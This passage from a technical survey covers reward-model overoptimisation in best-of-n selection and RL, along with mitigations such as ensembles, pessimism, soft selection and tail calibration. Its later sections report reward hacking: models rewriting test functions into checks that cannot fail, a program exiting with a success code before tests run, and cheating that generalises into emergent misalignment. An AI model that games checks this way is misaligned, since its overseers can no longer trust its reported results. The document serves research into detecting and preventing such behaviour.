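The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-16 with a perfect scorer has K = 1.84 nats and gains 1.77σ, close to the bound of 1.92σ.

The data limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they give no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew all their gold rewards could do no better than pick the best of that many normal draws. Together, the two limits give

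$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes within a constant factor of this bound by comparing every pair of about √(2M) answers once and selecting from the resulting ranking. A similar result holds when the labels are noisy. However, in the proof, each answer's score is its expected gold reward given the data, and optimising such a score never lowers the average gold reward. The theory therefore explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why quality falls beyond it. That fall comes from errors that real reward models make on unfamiliar answers.

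Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and took the value of n with the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

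The results are stronger evidence against fast growth with M than for square-root growth. For the same proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as the square root, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels were noiseless. Each fit used ten checkpoints, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. The comparisons came in groups of 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement with M may therefore come from a wider variety of prompts.

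Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence limit that grows like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. Best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1 nats, so the best n should grow roughly in proportion to M. A team that collects ten times as many comparisons could test an n ten times as large. The reward grows much more slowly. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the bound from 3.3σ to 3.9σ.

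The formula can't be used to choose n. With 10,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the two limits meet at about n = 545, but *AlpacaFarm* used about 10,000 human comparisons and found that the best n was around 16. Nobody knows p for a real task, and the theory assumes ideal use of every comparison. The law also may not hold for RL training, because Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and tilting, which they did by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers. They left policy training and human preferences for later work.

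### Noisy labels bring the peak closer

*AlpacaFarm* compared the effects of preference labels from people and from language models. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell for both best-of-n and PPO. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, which would have led a developer to optimise for much too long.

The consistency of the GPT-4 labels might explain the difference. A new human label disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Accuracy doesn't explain it, because the GPT-4 labels matched human majorities about as often as an individual person did. To test whether consistency mattered, the researchers flipped a share of the simulated labels at random. With none or 17.5% flipped, best-of-n kept improving as n grew. At 25%, its win rate began to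 fall at large n, and at 35% the effect was stronger. Replacing the one GPT-4 prompt with 13 different simulated annotators did not make the win rate fall unless the researchers also flipped labels.

In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues interpret the results at 25% noise as showing a decline beyond n = 16, and test selection rules that add a penalty to the score. That noise level is realistic, since labellers in preference studies commonly disagree about a quarter of the time.

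Overoptimisation can also happen without label noise. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels, and the gold reward still fell. They also used proxies smaller than the gold model and pushed best-of-n much further. Noise probably makes the reward model less accurate, so the fall begins earlier.

Cleaner labels also gave a better policy. When PPO was trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels, human judges preferred its answers to Davinci003's 50% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO with the noisy simulated labels, 44% for the starting model and 55% for PPO with human labels. Consistent machine labels may therefore be better than realistic noisy ones for training a model that will be deployed, but a team that wants to learn where quality peaks in human-trained systems needs the noisy ones.

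### What an ensemble of reward models changes

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes should get a lower score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean.

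Suppose all five reward models give a good answer a score of 2, while four give an exploit 3.5 and the fifth gives it −1. The good answer scores 2 under all three rules. The exploit's mean is 2.6, so selecting by the mean picks the exploit. Its lowest score is −1, so selecting by the lowest score picks the good answer. The third rule, which subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, also picks the good answer, because with λ = 0.5 the exploit gets 2.6 − 0.5 × 3.24 = 0.98.

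Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model when labels were noiseless, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The gold reward never started to fall under the lowest-score and variance rules, but it did under the mean when labels were noisy.

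With PPO, the same two rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered the gold reward considerably. In these experiments, ensembles of four or five models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

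Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, report less favourable results with human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members started from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. They used a larger reward model to judge how often a Reddit summary chosen by best-of-64 beat a single summary from the supervised model. When the scorers had 3 billion parameters, the win rate was 85.3% for a single scorer, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining.

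The differences were much larger under RL. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue assistant with their smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters each, and the table shows the assistant's score from the larger model. The ensembles use the mean score, and a smaller KL penalty means stronger optimisation.

| KL penalty β | Single reward model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
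|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Ensembles raise the peak and move it further out, but the score still falls in every column at the smallest penalty. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the score at β = 0.01 was still rising for the ensemble of separately pretrained models but had begun to fall for the single model.

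An ensemble of reward models can't catch an error that all its members share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after RL with an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. RL also doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Far from the training data, the members had all extrapolated in the same direction, so their scores agreed and the variance between them didn't reveal the error.

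A five-member ensemble also needs five times as much scoring, on every query with selection but only during training with RL.

### Finding the turning point

The proxy score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall, so it can't show when the decline begins. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that overoptimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and selection at query time, so both training and selection need an outside check. The easiest is a held-out scorer, which grades answers but isn't used to select them or to train the model.

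The held-out scorer should have as little in common with the proxy as possible. Training the two on separate preference data helps, but they can still make similar errors if they share pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this on Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models. One model picked the best of n summaries, and others graded its choices.

| n | Score from the model that selected | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
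|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, models with different pretraining from the selecting model scored the summaries 0.53 points lower than it did. Models with the same pretraining scored them only 0.25 points lower, so relying on those models would have missed about half of the gap. Even a check using different pretraining may miss some overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation in RL with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data than with their larger reward model.

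A growing gap is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't mean that quality has started to fall, because random noise alone makes the gap grow. The held-out gain per point of proxy gain is more informative. In the table, each fourfold increase in n raised the score from models with different pretraining about 76% as much as it raised the selecting model's score. This ratio held steady, as it would with random noise, and there is no sign of a peak by n = 64. In the four-answer example, the ratios are 0.84, 0.38 and −1.55. A sharp drop in the ratio is a warning that the peak is near, and a negative ratio means that the system has passed it.

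For selection, the one-batch estimate described earlier gives the proxy and held-out scores for every smaller n. For RL, the team has to save checkpoints and generate answers from each one to the same held-out prompts. In *AlpacaFarm*, the peak came within roughly the first fifth of the run, so checkpoints should be close together at the start.

Human checks are needed because learned scorers may all share the same error. To decide between n = 16 and n = 64, reviewers can compare the answer selected at each setting. If the 16 candidates are part of the batch of 64, both settings select the same answer a quarter of the time, and those questions need no review. For the remaining questions, 400 comparisons give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a clear preference but not a small one.

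Reading a few well-chosen answers can reveal an exploit long before a win rate does. In the four-answer example, ten single draws contain the exploit only 10% of the time, while ten answers from best-of-16 contain it 80% of the time and ten from best-of-256 almost always do. Before launch, a team can therefore run selection at a much larger n than it plans to use and read the highest-scoring answers. Answers on which the proxy and the held-out scorer disagree most are also worth reading, though a random sample is needed to estimate how common a problem is.

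Simple statistics, such as the length of the answers or the share that contain lists, can reveal errors that a whole ensemble shares. The team can compare these statistics with the same figures for preferred answers in the preference data. The comparison can also mislead. In *AlpacaFarm*, the average answer length under best-of-n grew from 479 characters at n = 4 to 680 at n = 128. Under PPO, it was 683 after 40 steps but only 496 after 200, well past the peak, so a team watching only length might have thought the problem was going away.

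Once quality has passed its peak, the team can lower n or return to an earlier checkpoint. After RL, the team should also test the model on other tasks, since a learned exploit can spread to them. When the peak is uncertain, stopping early is safer. In the four-answer example, quality is 1.32 at 8 draws, close to the 1.38 at 13 draws, but falls to 0.58 at 64.

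## How to stop selection from picking scoring errors

Lowering n limits the damage from scoring errors, but it also loses good answers that more draws would have found. Several other selection rules are meant to avoid the errors and keep the good answers. All of them must account for an effect that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

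### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose a model writes n equally good answers, and the scorer's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Selection then picks the answer the scorer overrates most, by an average of 1.8 points at n = 16 and 3.2 points at n = 1,000.

When the answers differ in quality, a high score can come from a good answer or from a large error. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With normal errors, quality keeps rising with n, as in Gao and colleagues' simplest case. With Laplace errors, which have a fatter tail, quality levels off. If huge errors are more common still, a very high score carries almost no information about quality, and the selected answers end up no better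 than a random draw. These results assume that the errors don't depend on quality. If the errors vary most on bad answers, even normal errors can make selection worse than a random draw.

A scorer's average accuracy is a poor predictor of this, because best-of-n depends mostly on roughly the top 1/n of scores. At n = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. In the four-answer example, the exploit makes up exactly that top 1%. The scorer in that example misorders only 2% of random pairs, yet choosing from a large enough batch does worse than taking a single answer.

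### What coverage and scoring error allow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect scorer. They compare the rule with a target policy q that gives better answers than the reference model. The regret is the target's mean true reward minus the rule's. How hard the target is to match depends on its coverage coefficient,

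$$C = \sum_y \frac{q(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and the target keeps only the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions, then C = 10. C is larger if the target relies on rarer answers.

Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on answers from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule, however many answers it draws, there are problems on which the regret is at least

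$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C = 100, this is 0.125. The square root appears because rare answers barely affect an average. If the scorer is wrong by e on answers with a total probability of 1/C, its mean squared error rises by e²/C. A scorer with a root-mean-square error of ε can therefore be wrong by ε√C on the answers that matter most.

For best-of-n, they prove an upper limit on regret with two parts. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, for rewards between 0 and 1 it is

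$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first part shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because more draws also produce rarer answers, on which the scorer's errors can be larger. The sum is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 54 for C = 10 and ε = 0.05. Because of the omitted factors, this formula is a guide to how the best n changes with C and ε, but not to its exact value.

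They also prove that this growth can occur. Suppose the scorer ranks a group of bad answers, with a total probability of 1/n, above everything else. At least one of them appears in about 63% of batches of n, and one then gets picked. The scorer's error on this group can be as large as ε√n without raising its average error above ε, so the possible loss grows with n. The worst case may be a different problem for each n, so the theorem doesn't predict where quality will peak for a particular scorer.

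Even at the best n, the regret of best-of-n can be about ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible rule achieves about ε. At ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01. The gap arises because raising n finds better answers but also weakens the protection against scoring errors.

### Accepting answers at random

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It distrusts high scores on answers that the reference model rarely gives, and uses a constant β to set how strongly. Its target maximises the mean score minus β times a chi-squared penalty, which equals half of the new policy's coverage coefficient minus one. The solution is

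$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-t}{\beta}\right)$$

where the cut-off t makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its score above t, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially. The algorithm samples from this distribution as follows, with R as the highest possible score:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the value of t at which the weights max(0, (r − t)/β) average 1 over the batch.
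3. Go through a batch of answers in turn, and accept each with probability (r − t)/(R − t), or never if its score is below t. The theory uses a fresh batch here, while the experiments reused the first.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra draw if the algorithm accepts none.

In the four-answer example, β = 0.11 gives t = 1. The algorithm then never accepts A or B, accepts C half the time and always accepts the exploit D. It needs about 18 draws on average and returns C 82% of the time, for a mean true quality of 1.45, compared with 1.38 for best-of-13. A larger N doesn't change this result, but lowering β to 0.02 reduces the mean quality to 0.35, so β still has to be chosen well. The β that achieves the best possible regret depends on C and ε, which a team won't usually know.

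On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues compared this method with best-of-8,192. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single draw, in percent, with reward models ordered from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral 7B, best-of-n | Mistral 7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
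| Llama | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented a clear loss, though for Phi-3-Mini the result was no better than not selecting. With the strongest, pessimism scored ten points lower than best-of-n on Mistral. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suggest that pass-or-fail tasks suit best-of-n. When the target keeps only the correct answers, no answer's probability rises by more than a factor of C, so tuned best-of-n should be close to optimal under their theory.

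### Why win rate gives a different verdict

Block also co-wrote a paper that defends best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by the win rate against the reference model, judged by true quality. They measure the scorer by its pairwise error ε_pw, roughly the share of random pairs that it puts in the wrong order. Up to a constant, no selection rule can guarantee a win-rate shortfall below

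$$\min_M\left\{M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M\right\}$$

where 𝓔_M is the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the reference probability. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n reaches this limit to within a logarithmic factor.

The two papers are consistent because win rate ignores how bad a bad answer is. In the four-answer example, the best n is 13 for mean quality and 10 for win rate. If the exploit's quality were −100 instead of −1, mean quality would be highest at n = 1, since every extra draw makes selecting the exploit more likely, but the best n for win rate would still be 10. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the problems on which best-of-n falls short depend on rare answers that have a large effect on mean reward but hardly affect win rate.

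The error measures differ in the same way. Multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the squared error, but it doesn't change the pairwise error or which answers best-of-n picks. For pass-or-fail tasks, win rate and mean reward are equivalent, so the two theories agree. On other tasks, a team can reasonably aim for win rate if its worst answers would only disappoint users, but mean reward is the better guide if a rare answer could do serious harm.

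Best-of-n can still go wrong under win rate when n is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing N answers and returning one at random from the top N/M. With M = 10, the system might draw 160 answers and pick any of the best 16. Only M controls how aggressive the selection is, so raising N doesn't make it more aggressive. In the four-answer example, sampling from exactly the top tenth gives C 90% of the time and the exploit, D, 10%, for a mean quality of 1.70. This example favors the method because C and D together make up exactly the top tenth, and at M = 64 mean quality falls to 0.08. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method's win-rate shortfall can be many times larger than this method's, but they report no experiments.

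### Capping n with labelled answers

Tuning n requires true quality labels, or labels from a stronger judge, for a sample of answers. As n grows, true quality can rise, fall and then rise again. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of answers are worth 0, the next 45% are worth 1, the next 4.95% are worth 0 and the top 0.05% are worth 1. Mean quality is then 0.45 at n = 1, 0.75 at n = 5, 0.10 at n = 50 and 0.92 at n = 5,000. This example contradicts a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues that would make the search easy, which says that quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a more limited result, that quality can't change direction more often as n grows than it does along the ranking from lowest to highest score. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if quality has a single peak along that ranking.

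An audit called tail calibration tests whether the highest-scoring answers are better than average. A team ranks the labelled answers to each prompt by score and averages the true quality at each rank across prompts. It then subtracts the overall mean quality from the mean for the top-ranked answers. A negative result means that the top-ranked answers are worse, on average, than answers chosen at random. The team uses half of the data to choose a cap on n, the number of answers sampled per prompt, and checks the cap on the other half.

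The slice of top scores being audited has to match the planned n. In the four-answer example, the top tenth has a mean quality 1.23 above average, so an audit of that slice would find nothing wrong. But the top 1% has a mean quality 1.47 below average, and almost half of the answers selected at n = 64 come from it. Similarly, a batch of 32 answers per prompt can't show how well selection from 1,000 would work.

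Gui, Shao and colleagues tested the audit on public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. Of the 65 combinations, six, all in code generation, had a negative result for the top eighth of scores. With the Eurus reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, any selection made the code worse. In the six flagged cases, capping n gave accuracy that was on average 9.2 points higher than best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points, because most needed no cap.

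Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which cases needed a cap almost as well as the audit did. A low average is therefore a useful warning, though a high one doesn't rule out the need for a cap. The audit also indicates which values of n are at risk. Input format can matter too. When the Tulu reward model scored answers to MATH-500 problems without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell six points by n = 256. With the questions included, accuracy showed no clear decline.

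### Softening the choice

For soft best-of-n, which can approximate the tilted distribution, Khalaf and colleagues give the probability of picking answer i from the n draws as

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For three answers with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the top answer is chosen 67% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% of the time at λ = 3. Unlike best-of-n, the rule uses the size of the scores, so a single very inflated score can still dominate the choice unless the scores are first converted to percentiles.

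The tuning method HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true quality. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the λ at which percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers that soft selection would return. At that point, favouring high scores more strongly brings no further gain. The same approach can set n for ordinary best-of-n.

In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, tuned soft selection had a mean true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. When they trained small reward models on preference labels with 25% noise, tuned soft selection reached the peak true reward and stayed there as n grew. When a reward model was wrong throughout, the best λ was zero, so the method can't make a useless scorer useful. On the public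 data that Gui, Shao and colleagues used, a rank-based version did about as well as capping n, but it still requires generating every answer.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers for each query and returns the top-scoring one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its output distribution is within 0.007 nats of a tilted distribution with the same mean score. The method has only one setting to tune, but true quality still falls if the average number of draws is too high.

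### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Other methods change the score instead of the rule for choosing. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict one of the reward model's internal layers on typical answers from the generator. A large prediction error on a new answer means it is probably unlike those the network trained on, so the penalty grows with the error. Training the network requires prompts and generated answers but no quality labels. The method needs access to the reward model's internal layers, which a paid scoring service may not provide, and it adds about the same order of computation as the reward model's own scoring.

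Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K and tested it with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best n and at n = 512.

| Scoring rule | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
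| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model raised accuracy and removed most of the decline. On the two harder sets, the penalty did better without the reward model, so it makes sense to test each one separately before combining them. A more accurate network made the method worse, probably because it also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

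Some of the gain may come from removing badly formatted answers. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty demoted a long wrong answer that ignored the required format. Their MATH-500 scores are also far below the 38% that *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* reports for single answers from a Llama model of the same size, so many answers may have failed on format alone. A format check would be a simpler way to remove those. The penalty could also demote an excellent answer because it is unusual.

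### Ranking behind a safety filter

Many systems first discard answers that a safety model rejects and then rank the rest with a reward model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how errors at the two stages combine. The filter lets a few unsafe answers through, and the reward model may then rank them highly. If 1% of all sampled answers are unsafe ones that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500.

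One experiment used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each, Llama Guard filtered them, and a separate classifier checked whether the selected answers were unsafe. The unsafe share was 9.1% at n = 1. At n = 256, it rose to 13.4% with a reward model called Beaver and fell to 6.8% with another called Skywork. The answers and the filter were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers that passed the filter.

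Chi-squared regularisation limits how strongly ranking can favour unsafe answers, but it can't remove them from the pool. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at n = 256, more often than plain best-of-n. A good reward model can rank unsafe answers lower, and regularisation weakens that effect too.

### Choosing actions for a robot

The same problem arises when the candidates are movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 75 short action sequences at a time for a simulated robot arm. They scored each sequence for progress and safety using a physics simulator with deliberate errors, such as wrong object positions.

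Across 60 tasks, more candidates still helped on average. The robot safely completed 43.8% of episodes without selection and 47.0% with 75 candidates, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was accurate. But results got worse on some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75.

Filtering out sequences that the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't stop selection from picking scoring errors. In a replay of saved decisions, the number of unsafe sequences that passed the filter and were selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

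Soft selection helped modestly. The table shows the share of episodes completed safely with 75 candidates. For each error, it uses the best setting that Khattar and colleagues highlight.

| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of nearly three points if the episodes are independent. The researchers also compared the settings on the same tasks they report, which tends to make the best setting look better than it is. Changing the balance between the safety and progress scores helped on the tasks near people but made both safety and completion worse overall when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

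### What to try first

A team can start with the cheapest changes and stop when the labelled data shows no further gain:

1. Label a sample of answers, with at least as many answers per prompt as the largest n under consideration. Measure quality as n grows, separately for each type of task, and cap n where it peaks. This also reduces the cost of every query.
2. If the top-ranked answers are poor, try a better scorer before a cleverer rule. On GSM8K, changing the reward model made far more difference than changing from best-of-n to pessimism. For systems with a safety filter, improve the filter as well, and check how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers that pass.
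3. If quality still falls within the range of n the team wants to use, try soft selection or a random choice from the top fraction. Both can reuse the same labels, and each adds one setting to tune.
4. If the remaining errors are mostly on strange-looking answers, and the reward model's internal layers are accessible, add the caution penalty. Compare it with a format check and with the penalty alone.
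5. Keep chi-squared rejection sampling for cases where n has to be large, the scorer is weak and rare bad answers are costly. It has the strongest guarantee for mean reward, but the evidence that it beats a well-tuned n is thin.

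## What changes when an exploit is learned into the weights

With best-of-n, a scoring error affects one answer and doesn't make errors on later queries more likely. RL training makes a rewarded exploit more common, and the model may then use it on prompts it wasn't trained on.

### One exploit under each method

Suppose a coding model has to pass a set of tests, and one answer in 1,000 contains a command that ends the program with a success code before any test runs. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, best-of-16 returns this exploit 1.6% of the time, no matter how many queries came before.

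Training draws far more answers in total, so the exploit is likely to appear in some of them. A batch of 512 answers contains it 40% of the time. In a group of eight where the other seven answers fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size. If each round of training then doubled its odds, the exploit would make up 51% of answers after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen. Real growth is less regular, and slower at first because many batches don't contain the exploit.

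*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let z be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common the trait is as

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Training spreads a trait that the reward doesn't measure if the answers that gain probability tend to have it. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones have a confident tone, so 42% of all its answers sound confident. An update that raises the share of correct answers to 60% also raises the share of confident ones to 48%. Best-of-n can have the same effect on the answers it returns, but it doesn't change the model, so its next batch starts from 42% again,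 while the next round of training starts from 48%.

If no sampled answer has the trait, the covariance is zero and training can't make the trait more common. The paper confirmed this by using GRPO to train a small table of possible actions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### How training refines an exploit

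An exploit that fails at first can improve during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two models, each with three to four billion parameters, write access to the function that tested their solutions to programming problems. The prompts didn't mention this access. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned 3 more.

For about the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the test function, but they included real checks that their own solutions failed. From roughly step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that can't fail, and soon most answers did this. The same three phases appeared with all five random seeds for each model. Best-of-n from the starting model could have returned the rewrite with print statements only if one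 of its samples already contained it.

Whether and when the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. Given easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them and never went back to the exploit. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models went back to the exploit sooner.

Other researchers report different results on how readily this happens. In *Steering RL Training*, which uses a similar setup, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to overwrite its tests within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and ended up doing so 79% of the time. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for them. Overwriting a test function is easy to discover, but harder exploits may never appear among the samples.

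### The debate over which method is safer

After Gao and colleagues published their overoptimisation curves in 2022, participants on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, debated whether selection is safer than RL. High scores and true answers tend to go together in the reference model's output. The argument for selection is that it leaves the process that produces those answers unchanged, while training changes it and could strengthen whatever in the network earns high ratings without strengthening whatever finds the truth.

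One participant illustrated this with two correlated quantities, which can stand for an answer's score and its true quality. Suppose both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws raises the score by 3.24 on average and the quality by 1.62. Changing the distribution itself could raise the average score by the same amount without changing quality.

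The same example shows how policies with equal KL divergence can carry different risks. Raising the score by 3.24 without raising quality takes 7.0 nats. At 7.0 nats, the tilted distribution would raise quality by 1.87. The tilted distribution needs only 5.3 nats to raise the score by 3.24, so a KL penalty favours policies that keep score and quality linked. But trained models often don't reach the tilted distribution, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that link.

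The main reply was that selection looks safe largely because people use so little of it. RL can produce answers whose probability under the reference model is e⁻³⁰ or less. Selection would need about e³⁰ samples, or ten trillion, to find them. Nobody will draw that many, but selecting the best of e³⁰ samples would not clearly be safe either. An exploit that the reference model writes once in a trillion answers would appear in almost every batch of that size. If raters prefer simple answers and the simplest answers are often false, enough optimisation by either method will favour false ones. The same critic guessed, without much confidence, that RL would strengthen a model's ability to find the truth almost as much as its tendency to seek high ratings, which would make its results similar to those of selection.

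In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of text. They argue more broadly that the safest known way to get advanced work from it is to condition it, which means sampling only from the cases that meet some requirement. Prompting is their main example, but they also count RL with a KL penalty as conditioning, so their argument doesn't simply favour selection over training.

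They also point out that we can condition only on what we can observe. If a camera shows a diamond in a vault, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have put a screen in front of the camera. A reward model's score is an observation of this kind, so selecting for high scores can return answers that only look good.

Selection can't change the generator, so part of this dispute can be settled by definition. How far training separates scores from quality is an empirical question. Gao and colleagues found similar gold rewards at equal proxy scores, which is evidence against a large difference between training and selection. But one participant in the debate worried more about the gap between a quick human rating and the verdict of a research group with unlimited time, and an experiment with a model as the judge couldn't measure that gap.

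### Whether exploits spread to other tasks

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that learning an exploit can change a model's behavior beyond the task it was trained on. The researchers taught a model several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through training on synthetic documents. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment.

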